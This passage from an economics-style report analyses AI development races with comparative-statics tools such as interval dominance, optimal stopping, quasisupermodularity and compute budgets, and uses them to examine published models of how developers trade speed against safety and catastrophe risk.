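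|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 11% | 74% | 15% | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| 0.33 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The probabilities are the same in all three calculations. The last two columns differ because the square root compresses large values more than small ones. A safe win was worth 8 more than a rival's safe win and is now worth only 2 more, while a rival's safe win is still worth 1 more than disaster. The developer therefore has less to gain from speed and just as much to lose. At a speed of 1/3, its expected payoff is no better than at a speed of zero.

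Economists describe this as a change in the attitude to risk. A developer that maximizes its average payoff is risk-neutral, so it values an even chance of 9 or 0 as much as a certain 4.5. A developer that maximizes the average square root of its payoff values the same gamble at 1.5, the square root of 2.25. It is risk-averse, because it would accept a certain 2.25 in place of a gamble that averages 4.5.

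Two kinds of rescaling can be applied to the outcome values inside the expectation without changing the choice. One adds the same number to every value, as the translation of Roussel and colleagues' model already did. The other multiplies every value by the same positive number, which multiplies the average by that number. Any other rescaling, apart from combinations of these two, can change the choice when there are three or more distinct outcome values.

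When payoffs take only two distinct values, any increasing rescaling leaves the best choice unchanged, because it amounts to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The race with B = 0 has only two payoffs, W and 0, so the best speed is 0.41 for both risk-averse and risk-neutral developers.

The two kinds of rescaling are easy to confuse because both are often described as changing the units of the payoff. An ordinal condition relies on a ranking of the options, which involves more than a ranking of the outcomes when each option is a gamble. Kartik and colleagues criticize the usual approach for restricting choices, often without saying so, to options whose outcomes are certain.

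### Stakes that nobody can measure

People may agree on how to rank the outcomes of an AI race but not on how much better one is than another. Suppose everyone accepts that a safe win is better than a rival's safe win, and that both are better than disaster. Each row of the next table is consistent with that ranking, and the payoffs in each row after the first are the squares of those in the row before. The best speeds are calculated with the same S and p.

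| Value of a safe win | Value of a rival's safe win | Value of disaster | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 81 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |

The best speed ranges from zero to nearly the speed at which a safe win is most likely. A sum of money, such as a company's market value, does not show which row is right, because it does not measure how much the company's owners would sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

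The direction of the response to a larger prize is more robust than the speed the developer chooses. With B and the value of disaster held fixed, a larger W also means a larger √W, so the risk-averse developer faces the same kind of problem as the risk-neutral one, with a smaller prize. The previous section's result that a larger prize never lowers the chance of a safe win therefore holds for both.

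Rescaling payoffs can, however, reverse the developer's response to a rival. If the rival's speed rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the developer's best speed rises from 0.31 to 0.33 with outcome values of 9, 1 and 0, but falls from 0.21 to 0.18 with values of 3, 1 and 0 (both calculated here with the ratio contest). So two analysts who agree on every probability and on the ranking of the outcomes could still disagree about whether a faster rival speeds the developer up or slows it down.

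Some models of the race require a number for the loss. Tan uses a preemption game, in which moving first brings an advantage, to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. In most investment models, the most that an investor can lose is the money already spent. Tan adds a "systemic ruin parameter", a further loss that is shared globally and linked to the speed of development. The decision to move first depends on how much worse ruin is than a lost investment, so knowing only that it is worse is not enough.

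The size of the loss can also determine the sign of a prediction. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a model published by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at the critical size. The sign of an expected value depends on how bad doom is relative to success, so a different scale for the outcomes would presumably move the critical size. In that case, a regulator considering a limit on the firms' computing power would need an estimate of the loss to know whether the limit would raise or lower the risk.

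## What does interval dominance add?

Single crossing places a condition on every pair of options, including pairs that don't affect the choice, such as speeds of 0 and 0.75 for the developer whose rival speeds up from 0.1 to 0.3. Interval dominance drops the condition for such pairs.

Let f be the payoff at a low value of the parameter and g the payoff at a high value, and take two options x′ < x″. Interval dominance restricts this pair only if, under f, x″ is at least as good as every option from x′ to x″. In that case it requires two things:

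- g(x″) ≥ g(x′);
- if f(x″) > f(x′), then g(x″) > g(x′).

Under interval dominance, a pair of options is exempt if some option between them beats the higher one, x″, under f. Against the slower rival, a speed of 0.2 beats 0.75, so the pair 0 and 0.75 is exempt.

### A capacity decision

Quah and Strulovici introduce the condition with a firm that builds a plant and sells its output at a fixed price of 1. The firm pays for all its capacity but sells no more than customers demand. In the numbers chosen here, each unit of capacity costs 0.3. When demand is low, customers want 4 units and each costs 0.2 to produce. When demand is high, they want 5 units and each costs 0.6 to produce, perhaps because the boom has raised energy prices.

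| Capacity | Profit, low demand | Profit, high demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

With low demand, profit rises by 0.5 per unit of capacity up to 4 and then falls by 0.3 per unit. With high demand, it rises by 0.1 per unit up to 5 and then falls by 0.3 per unit. A capacity of 7 is better than 2 when demand is low and worse when demand is high, so single crossing fails, but the best capacity still rises from 4 to 5.

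Interval dominance holds here. With low demand, a capacity can be at least as profitable as every smaller one only if it is 4 or less, because any larger plant earns less than a slightly smaller one. With high demand, profit is still rising throughout the range up to 4. The same reasoning applies to any two payoffs that each have a single peak, and the condition then requires only that the peak does not move down. Interval dominance is therefore more useful when a payoff has several peaks or when we cannot locate the peak.

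### The theorem

Quah and Strulovici prove that if g dominates f in this sense, the set of best choices under g lies above the set under f, in the strong set order, on every interval of options. An interval is a set of options that contains every available option between any two of its members.

The proof is close to the one for single crossing. Let a be a best choice under f and b a best choice under g, on the same interval, and suppose that a > b. The interval contains every choice between b and a, and a is at least as good as each of them under f, so interval dominance applies to the pair. So g(a) ≥ g(b), and a is also best under g. If f(a) were greater than f(b), then g(a) would be greater than g(b), which contradicts b being best under g. Therefore f(a) = f(b), and b is also best under f.

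This proof works only if the set of choices has no gaps. If the firm can build only a plant of capacity 2 or 7, it chooses 7 when demand is low and 2 when demand is high. A minimum or maximum capacity leaves an interval, so the theorem still applies. With a minimum of 4.5, the firm chooses 4.5 when demand is low and 5 when demand is high.

The converse also holds if g has a best choice on every closed range of options, a mild condition that Quah and Strulovici call regularity. Suppose that x″ is at least as good under f as everything from x′ to x″, but that interval dominance fails for this pair. On the menu running from x′ to x″, x″ is then a best choice under f. If g(x′) > g(x″), then x″ is not a best choice under g, so the best set no longer contains its highest option and has not risen. If instead g(x′) = g(x″) while f(x″) > f(x′), then either x″ is again not best under g, or x′ and x″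 are both best under g even though x′ was not best under f. The strong set order rules out both cases.

Regularity holds for any finite menu and any continuous payoff. It also allows the upward jump in the winner-take-all race, where the developer wins if it matches its rival's speed of 0.6. If the rival won ties, a developer with a large prize would want to exceed 0.6 by as little as possible, so no best speed would exist.

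*Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2007) shows that, for regular payoffs, the condition also has a mirror image. If the lower of two options is at least as good under g as every option up to and including the higher one, then it is also at least as good as the higher one under f, and strictly better if it is strictly better than the higher one under g. So an observer who sees a lab prefer a slow schedule to every faster one when the parameter is high can infer that the lab would also prefer it to every faster one when the parameter is lower.

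### A test on slopes

Checking interval dominance directly requires knowing which options beat everything below them. For smooth payoffs, a test on slopes avoids this. If there is a positive function α(x) that never falls as x rises, and

g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x)

at every x, then g dominates f. Section 2 used the same comparison with a single number α. Here α can grow with the choice.

To see why the test works, take a pair for which x″ is at least as good under f as everything between x′ and x″. Let R(x) = f(x″) − f(x) be the gain that remains when the developer goes from x to x″, which is never negative. Integration by parts over the range from x′ to x″ gives

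∫α(x)f′(x)dx = α(x′)R(x′) + ∫α′(x)R(x)dx.

The last term is at least zero because α does not fall and R is not negative. Since g′ is at least αf′, we have

g(x″) − g(x′) ≥ α(x′)[f(x″) − f(x′)],

so a gain under f remains a gain under g.

The weights must not fall with x. Suppose that f first falls by 1 and then rises by 2 as x goes from x′ to x″. With weights of 1 and 3, the loss is 1 and the gain is 6, so the total is still positive. With weights of 3 and 1, the loss is 3 and the gain is 2, so the total becomes negative.

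If α is constant, its slope is zero, so the last term disappears and the inequality holds for every pair, whether or not x″ beats everything in between. Single crossing therefore holds. If α grows, single crossing can fail. Let f(x) = 2x − x² for x between 0 and 2, which peaks at 1 and equals zero at both ends. Let α be 1 up to the peak and x beyond it, and let g start at zero with slope αf′. Then g also peaks at 1 but falls faster afterwards, reaching −0.67 at x = 2. The two ends tie under f, but the lower end is better under g, so single crossing fails. The best choice is 1 under both f and g.

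### When to stop

Optimal stopping, the choice of when to end an activity, is the standard application. Suppose that a project yields a cash flow u(s) at time s, which may be positive or negative, and that its owner can stop at any time t. With a discount rate δ, the value of stopping at t is

V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−δs)u(s)ds.

An owner with a lower discount rate cares more about the future, so it seems obvious that they should stop later. Single crossing usually can't be used to show this because, as Quah and Strulovici note, stopping problems typically violate it, and V usually has many peaks. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici 2013) illustrates the problem with the example of a project that makes money, then loses money, then makes money again. In the version below, the project earns 1 in the first year, loses 1.2 in the second and earns 1.5 in the third.

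| Stop after | Value at a 30% discount rate | Value at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| 3 years | 0.81 | 1.09 |

The less patient owner stops after one year and the more patient owner stops after three. Single crossing fails because the less patient owner prefers stopping after two years to stopping immediately, while the more patient owner prefers stopping immediately. Neither would stop after two years, since both do better by stopping after one.

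By the slope test, a lower discount rate never leads to earlier stopping, whatever the cash flow and however many peaks V has. The slope of V is e^(−δt)u(t), and lowering the rate from δ to δ₀ multiplies it by e^((δ − δ₀)t), which is positive and grows with t. The lower rate also never reduces the value of the project.

Since the multiplier here is never less than 1, the direction of the choice stays the same if the owner also pays an upfront fee that grows with the planned length of the project, such as an equipment lease. Quah and Strulovici show that interval dominance alone does not guarantee this. The result requires the gains themselves to be at least as large under g as under f, for the pairs that interval dominance covers.

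Quah and Strulovici extend the stopping result to random cash flows and to discount rates that change over time, and they identify several ways in which it can fail:

- The owner may be unable to stop at every date. If the only choices in the table are to stop at once or after two years, the more patient owner stops earlier.
- Ending the project may itself have a cost. If an unpleasant task gets worse the longer a person postpones it, an impatient person may leave it to the last minute while a patient one does it immediately. Quah and Strulovici credit Amartya Sen with the example of a patient agent who stops polluting earlier.
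- The owner may control how fast the project runs as well as when it ends. In their counterexample, an early stage earns a little if the agent goes through it slowly and loses a little if the agent hurries, and a very profitable stage follows. A more patient agent accepts the small loss and hurries, so it also finishes sooner.

The last case could arise in AI testing. A more patient lab might hire more testers at the start, finish the same tests sooner and release earlier than a less patient one.

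### How long to test before release

Suppose a developer could release a system today, but further testing would make it safer or more valuable. Let G(t) be the value of releasing it at time t, and let B(t) be the value to the developer if a rival releases first, at time t. B(t) includes the chance that the rival's release ends in disaster, so it is broader than the losing stake B in the race payoff. The rival arrives at a constant rate λ. At λ = 0.5 per year, the average wait is two years, and there is a 61 percent chance that the rival has not arrived after one year. The model assumes that the developer's choices don't affect λ, although a real rival would react to them.

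The developer's payoff from planning to release at t is

V(t) = e^(−(δ+λ)t)G(t) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−(δ+λ)s)B(s)ds.

The first term covers the case in which the rival has not arrived by t, and the second covers every earlier date at which it might arrive. The slope of this payoff is

V′(t) = e^(−(δ+λ)t)[G′ − δG − λ(G − B)].

The terms in the bracket are the gain from a little more testing, the cost of delay and the expected loss from being overtaken.

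This report's own derivation compares a slow rival, with arrival rate λ, and a faster one, with rate λ₁. If G ≥ B at every date, replacing λ with λ₁ cannot raise the bracket, so the slope of the payoff against the slow rival is at least e^((λ₁ − λ)t) times the slope against the fast one. This multiplier is positive and grows with t, so by the slope test the payoff against the slow rival dominates the other. A faster rival therefore never makes the developer test for longer, even if the payoff is not concave or has several peaks. A lower discount rate never shortens testing, provided that G is not negative.

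Quah and Strulovici find the same direction for a firm choosing when to launch a product. The firm's profit grows with the time it spends on the product unless a rival launches first, and being second at any date is worth less than launching at that date. If the firm comes to believe an early rival launch is less likely, in a sense that includes a lower λ, it launches later. They do not restrict how the profit from being second changes over time, but they assume waiting always increases the profit from an unopposed launch, whereas the derivation above allows G to fall.

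Suppose a developer's system is worth 100 for the first 23 months. Its value rises to 300 during the 24th month, when a safety certificate lets the developer sell it to hospitals and banks. The discount rate is 10 percent a year. This payoff has two peaks, at immediate release and at two years. The table shows the best release date when being second is worth nothing and when it is worth 2 more than releasing.

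| Rival's arrival rate (average wait) | Being second is worth 0 | Being second is worth G + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year (5 years) | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 a year (4 months) | at once | at once |
| 10 a year (5 weeks) | at once | 2 years |

When being second is worth nothing, the developer tests for two years if the rival's arrival rate is below about 0.45 a year and releases immediately if it is higher. The release date never gets later as the rival's arrival rate rises.

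This argument fails when being second is worth more than releasing. A faster rival then raises the bracket, because the developer gains from being overtaken, but also makes the developer less likely to reach the date of the certificate, which reduces the value of waiting for it. These opposing effects are why the last column goes from waiting to releasing and back to waiting. B could exceed G if, for example, the rival tests more carefully or the second company can cheaply copy a product that already works.

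The effect of a change in B itself is easier to sign. If B falls at every date, the bracket falls at every date too, so the developer never tests for longer, whether or not G exceeds B. We need to know how G compares with B to predict the effect of a faster rival, but not the effect of a worse second place.

### Two published models of timing

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary manuscript, model two states that compete to be the first to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, deployment is safe.

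Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and disaster is worth −1, where e is the degree of enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each payoff makes winning worth 1, losing worth 1 − e and disaster worth 0. Suppose a state's deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins, while its rival can deploy safely. Deploying is then worth 0.8 on average, which is better than losing if e exceeds 0.2 (this application of the payoffs is this report's own). The situation where a faster rival has no predictable effect could therefore arise between two friendly states but not between two hostile ones.

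Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never lowers the overall risk of disaster. This agrees with the testing problem, where a lower B never lengthens testing. But their result allows both states to respond to each other and, when there are several equilibria, applies to the one with the lowest risk.

A closer race, by contrast, can raise or lower the overall risk in their model. If enmity is high and the less advanced technology works reasonably well, a state that is behind deploys at the limit of its knowledge because it has little other chance of winning. In one of their examples, this carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If the state catches up, it can deploy an equally capable technology with a 1 percent risk, so the overall risk falls. If enmity is moderate, the state that is behind waits, and the overall risk rises when it catches up.

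Safer technology can also increase the risk of disaster. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys at the limit of its knowledge before reaching level 3 if doing so carries a risk above about 20 percent, but both always do if the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes both states less cautious. Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for tied states and use numerical calculations for races with a leader.

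Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that second place in the race to AGI is worth almost nothing. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gets a share 1 − s of its value V, while the follower gets s, which is close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both lose D. With a probability π that the system is safe, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
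follower: sπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2s)π), and this threshold does not depend on D. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − s)π), which increases with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and s = 0, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75 if D is 10, and from 1.25 to 6.25 if D is 20.

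Tan concludes that a larger disaster does not deter the race. This result depends on comparing leading and following at a single date, with the same π for both. Tan leaves the choice of when to deploy for future research. We can put these payoffs into the testing problem, with the leader's payoff as G and the follower's as B. D still cancels from G − B, but it remains in G′, because each month of testing makes the disaster less likely, and in δG, because delay postpones the risk. Both effects favour waiting, so a larger D never shortens testing.

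The following table, also calculated here, uses V = 10, I = 1, s = 0 and a discount rate of 5 percent. As in Tan, the probability that the system is safe after t years of research is 1 − e^(−t) (with a learning rate of 1).

| Rival's arrival rate, per year | Months of testing, D = 10 | Months of testing, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| without limit | 1.3 | 1.3 |

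Tan's result appears in the last row, where the rival could deploy at any moment. The developer then releases as soon as leading is as good as following, whatever the size of the disaster. Against any slower rival, a larger disaster means more testing. This weakens Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would fail to slow the race. If such an event convinced developers that D was larger than they had thought, they would test for longer unless they expected a rival to deploy almost immediately.

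The suicide region still exists after this change. With D = 100 and an arrival rate of 2 a year, the developer releases after 24 months, when the system has an 86 percent chance of being safe and the expected payoff is about −6. It does so because waiting for the rival to deploy would be even worse.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the comparison between leading and following. One is a liability that only the leader must pay, backed by money deposited before deployment. It lowers only the leader's payoff, so it does not cancel in the comparison, and in the testing problem it lengthens testing at every arrival rate. The other is to share the prize. With the numbers above and D = 10, giving the follower 40 percent would raise the threshold for deployment from 1.25 to 6.25, the level that maximizes the two players' combined payoff. Tan acknowledges that a liability would have to be twice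 the cost of the disaster to do the same, and that it would be impossible to collect if the disaster were global ruin.

The cancellation also depends on both players being equally likely to deploy a safe system. Tan considers a player who believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. D no longer cancels for this player, and a larger disaster makes it more eager to deploy first, whereas it makes a player with the opposite belief less eager. Suppose V = 10, I = 1, s = 0 and D = 100, and a developer gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 90 percent. Leading is then worth −13 and following −10, so being second is worth more than releasing, and the direction of the developer's response to a faster rival is no longer known.

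## What if speed and safety are chosen together?

So far a developer has chosen only its speed, which has determined any loss of safety. Suppose it now chooses both a speed z and a safety effort s, such as the amount of testing. Each option is a pair (z, s), and some options can't be ordered relative to each other. For example, (0.6, 0.4) is faster than (0.3, 0.7) but involves less safety work, so neither lies above the other.

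Lattice theory deals with this by adding two pairs. The higher pair takes the larger speed and the larger effort, here (0.6, 0.7), and the lower pair takes the smaller of each, (0.3, 0.4). A lattice is an ordered set in which any two members have a higher and a lower member of this kind. A sublattice is a subset of a lattice that contains the higher and lower pairs for any two of its members. If the developer can set speed anywhere in one range and effort anywhere in another, its options form a sublattice.

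The strong set order extends to options that pair a speed with a safety level. When comparing two options, the pair with the higher speed and higher safety level found in either one replaces the larger number, and the pair with the lower of each replaces the smaller.

### Quasisupermodularity

Take two pairs a and b, with higher pair h and lower pair l. A payoff U is quasisupermodular if two statements hold for every a and b:

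- if U(a) ≥ U(l), then U(h) ≥ U(b);
- if U(a) > U(l), then U(h) > U(b).

With a = (0.6, 0.4) and b = (0.3, 0.7), moving from l to a raises speed from 0.3 to 0.6 at a safety effort of 0.4, and moving from b to h raises speed by the same amount at an effort of 0.7. Quasisupermodularity requires that if going faster is better for the developer at the lower effort, it is also better at the higher effort. Swapping a and b gives the same requirement for effort, so if raising effort is better at the lower speed, it must also be better at the higher speed.

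The cardinal version, supermodularity, requires U(h) − U(b) to be at least as large as U(a) − U(l). For a smooth payoff, this means the slope in speed never falls as effort rises. A supermodular payoff is always quasisupermodular. So is any payoff whose logarithm is supermodular, because quasisupermodularity depends only on how the payoff ranks the choices.

### The full theorem

Barthel and Sabarwal state Milgrom and Shannon's theorem in a form that lets the options and the parameter t change together. The set of best choices rises in the strong set order whenever the option set, t, or both rise, if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular at every t and has single crossing in the choice and t. Single crossing now applies only to pairs of choices that can be ordered.

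The proof extends the one for a single choice. Let a be best at t in the option set L, and let b be best at t′ in the option set H, where t′ ≥ t and H lies above L. Let l be the componentwise minimum of a and b, and let h be their componentwise maximum. Since l belongs to L, U(a, t) ≥ U(l, t). Quasisupermodularity then gives U(h, t) ≥ U(b, t), and single crossing gives U(h, t′) ≥ U(b, t′). Since h belongs to H and b is best there at t′, h is also best. If l were not best at t, all of these inequalities would be strict, and h would beat b at t′, contradicting that b is best in H. So l is best at t.

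To see why quasisupermodularity is necessary, suppose that U(a) ≥ U(l) but U(h) < U(b). The developer first chooses between l and a, then between b and h. The second menu is higher in the strong set order, but a is a best option on the first menu and b is the only best option on the second. A developer that chose a, the faster and less careful option, may therefore move to b, the slower and more careful one.

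Amir and Rietzke explain the two conditions as two channels. Single crossing ensures that the direct effect of the parameter on each choice, with the others held fixed, is upward. Quasisupermodularity ensures that the choices then reinforce each other. (The next section takes up their weaker condition for comparing two policies.)

If speed and safety don't reinforce each other, raising a parameter that favours speed can reduce safety effort. In this invented example, a lab has too few senior engineers to do both jobs well, and a government offers a bonus of 2 for going fast.

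| Option | Payoff without the bonus | Payoff with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, little safety work | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, little safety work | 1 | 3 |
| Slow, much safety work | 2 | 2 |
| Fast, much safety work | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The bonus never makes a slower or less careful option more attractive, so single crossing holds. But going fast is worthwhile only if the lab does little safety work, which violates quasisupermodularity. With the bonus, the lab switches from slow and careful to fast and careless.

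### An example in which speed and safety reinforce each other

Safety work can also make speed less dangerous. Suppose that the losing stake B is zero and that the logarithm of the payoff, apart from the prize, is

ln p(z) − ze^(−ks) − cs.

The first term comes from the chance of winning. The second is the total hazard H = ze^(−ks), which gives a chance e^(−H) of no disaster. The hazard is proportional to speed z and falls exponentially with safety effort s at a rate k, the productivity of safety work. The last term is the loss from the delay that safety work causes. The results for this payoff are derived in this report.

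The slope of the log payoff in speed is p′(z)/p(z) − e^(−ks), which rises with safety effort s, so speed and safety effort reinforce each other. More safety effort makes an extra unit of speed less dangerous, and more speed creates more hazard for safety effort to remove.

A lower delay cost c favours effort and has no direct effect on speed, so by the theorem neither choice falls. In the ratio contest with a rival at speed 1 and k = 4, suppose c falls from 1 to 0.5, perhaps because a government evaluates systems faster. The best effort then rises from 0.62 to 1.01 and the best speed from 3 to 7. If speed had stayed at 3, effort would have risen only to 0.79. The rest of the increase in effort, and all of the increase in speed, occur because speed and effort reinforce each other.

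The theorem also covers limits on the choices themselves. With k = 2 and c = 1, the developer chooses a speed of 1 and an effort of 0.35, and the hazard is 0.50. A rule that requires an effort of at least 1 moves the option set up, so speed cannot fall. Speed rises to 2.26, but the hazard still drops to 0.31. A speed limit of 0.5 moves the option set down, so effort cannot rise. The developer stops all safety work, and the hazard stays at 0.50.

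### Better safety tools

An increase in k, the productivity of safety work, is harder to sign. At any given effort, a higher k makes speed less dangerous, so its direct effect on speed is upward. For effort, the slope of the log payoff is kze^(−ks) − c, and this changes with k at the rate

ze^(−ks)(1 − ks).

The direct effect on effort is therefore positive when ks is below 1 and negative when ks is above 1. A better tool removes more hazard per unit of work, but it also leaves less hazard to remove. Single crossing fails, so the theorem does not determine which way the pair (z, s) moves.

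A change of variable recovers part of the answer. Let m = ks be the protection that the developer achieves. The log payoff is then ln p(z) − ze^(−m) − (c/k)m. Speed and protection reinforce each other, and a higher k changes only the last term, where it reduces the loss from each unit of protection. By the theorem, neither speed nor protection ever falls as k rises. Safety effort, m/k, and total hazard, ze^(−m), have no guaranteed direction, because a rise in m works against the rise in k in the first and against any rise in z in the second.

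The table shows the ratio contest again, with a rival at speed 1 and c = 1.

| Productivity of safety work, k | Speed | Safety effort | Total hazard | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 8 | 7.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 88% |

Effort rises until k is about 3.8 and then falls. The direct effect turns negative earlier, at about 2.2, but effort keeps rising because the developer is going faster and has more hazard to remove.

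The hazard falls throughout this table because of the first-order condition for effort. An extra unit of effort removes kH of hazard and costs c, so a developer that does any safety work continues until H = c/k. This also explains why the speed limit of 0.5 did not reduce the hazard.

Better tools can still raise the hazard if they lead a developer to enter the race. This happens when the logit contest replaces the ratio contest, with a sensitivity of 1 and a rival at speed 3. At k = 0.7 the developer stays at a speed of 0, where it causes no hazard and has a 5 percent chance of winning. At k = 0.8 its best speed is about 3.7, and the hazard is 1.25, which leaves a 29 percent chance of no disaster. The hazard then falls as k rises further, to 0.5 at k = 2.

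### A fixed compute budget

Speed and safety often draw on the same chips. Suppose the developer has one unit of compute to divide between them, so z + s cannot exceed 1. The pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) both use the whole budget. Their higher pair, (0.6, 0.7), would need 1.3 units, more than the developer has. Their lower pair, (0.3, 0.4), would leave 0.3 units idle.

The affordable pairs are therefore not a sublattice, and the proof fails at the step that uses the higher pair. The set of affordable pairs does not lie above itself in the strong set order, so the theorem does not apply when the payoff changes and the budget stays the same.

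The compute budget can also reverse how the developer's speed responds to c. In the ratio contest with k = 4, raising c from 0.5 to 1 lowers the developer's speed from 7 to 3 when compute is unlimited. With one unit of compute, the same change raises its speed from 0.73 to 0.78. Costlier delay still discourages safety work, but the compute this frees now goes to speed.

One remedy is to reduce the problem to a single share. If the developer uses its whole budget, a speed of z leaves 1 − z for safety, so it chooses only z. Any two numbers have an order, so quasisupermodularity holds automatically and we only have to check single crossing or interval dominance. The race payoff in the first section works this way, as does Gan's research share. In the example above, the delay cost becomes c(1 − z), which adds c to the slope of the payoff in speed, so a higher c never lowers speed, whatever the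 contest.

This remedy works less well if compute has a third use, such as serving customers, because the developer still has to choose two shares whose sum cannot exceed 1.

### Comparing budgets

The same obstacle arises in consumer theory, where a richer shopper's affordable bundles do not lie above a poorer one's in the strong set order. In *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, Quah overcomes it with a weaker order on sets of options and a stronger condition on the payoff.

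Suppose that the compute budget grows from 1 to 1.2, and take (0.6, 0.4) from the smaller budget and (0.3, 0.9) from the larger one. The higher pair, (0.6, 0.9), again exceeds even the larger budget. Quah therefore lowers effort in the higher pair by 0.3 and raises it by the same amount in the lower pair, (0.3, 0.4). This gives (0.6, 0.6), which the larger budget just allows, and (0.3, 0.7), which the smaller one just allows. The rectangle of four pairs has become a parallelogram. The larger budget lies above the smaller one in Quah's order for speed because such a shift exists whenever the pair from the smaller budget is the faster one.

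The payoff must satisfy a condition on each parallelogram. Here, if (0.6, 0.4) is at least as good as (0.3, 0.7), then (0.6, 0.6) must be at least as good as (0.3, 0.9), and if the first preference is strict, the second must be too. Quah proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the best choices to rise in his order whenever the option set does. So if a best pair exists under the larger budget, then for every best pair under the smaller budget, some best pair under the larger one is at least as fast.

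The condition holds if the payoff is supermodular and has diminishing returns to effort at any fixed speed. The matching result for effort requires diminishing returns to speed at any fixed effort. In the log example, the payoff is supermodular, and the logarithm of p has diminishing returns in both the ratio and the logit contest. Speed and safety are therefore both normal goods for the developer, which in consumer theory are goods people buy more of when they become richer.

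However, the hazard can rise or fall when speed and safety effort both increase. The next table, also calculated for this report, uses the logit contest with a rival at speed 3, k = 0.5 and no delay cost.

| Compute budget | Speed | Safety effort | Total hazard | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 0.73 | 48% |
| 8 | 3.70 | 4.30 | 0.43 | 65% |
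| 12 | 5.08 | 6.92 | 0.16 | 85% |

A regulator that cut this developer's compute from 12 to 4 would slow it down but make a disaster more likely. A further cut to 1 would slow it down more and make a disaster less likely than at 4.

Quah's results apply only to options that vary continuously, and his framework does not allow the payoff to depend on a parameter. Barthel and Sabarwal relax both restrictions. They allow up to two of the choices to come in whole units, but show that the comparison of budgets can fail with three. For example, a lab that divides whole computing clusters among research, safety and products might choose (1, 0, 0) with one cluster and (0, 1, 1) with two. No shift by whole clusters fits both budgets, so the lab could reduce its research when it gets a second cluster.

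### Resources and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the model as an extension of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model that adds market structure.

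When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom given that AGI arrives goes up. Gan also finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided the industry's hazard at a common research share does not depend on the number of labs.

Firms above the critical market size race for an AGI even though they expect to lose from it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

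The effect of resources per firm on the conditional doom risk changes sign at the same size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms, because they let firms do safety work alongside capability research.

A small model built here reproduces the pattern and suggests a reason for it. Its assumptions are simpler than a real industry and need not match theirs. Each of n firms has resources R and puts a share x into speed, which gives it a chance xR per year of reaching AGI. A system built by a firm with share x causes doom with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, doom costs every firm 1, and the discount rate r is 10 percent a year. If each firm responds optimally to the others and all choose the same share, that share solves

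(3n − 1)x² − (n − 1 − 4r/R)x − r/R = 0.

The table compares R = 0.1 with R = 1. The second column gives each firm's average payoff for R = 0.1 at the moment some firm reaches AGI.

| Firms | Payoff when AGI arrives | Doom risk given AGI, R = 0.1 | Doom risk given AGI, R = 1 | Average wait, R = 0.1 | Average wait, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 24% | 21% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
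| 6 | −0.15 | 27% | 29% | 6 years | 7 months |

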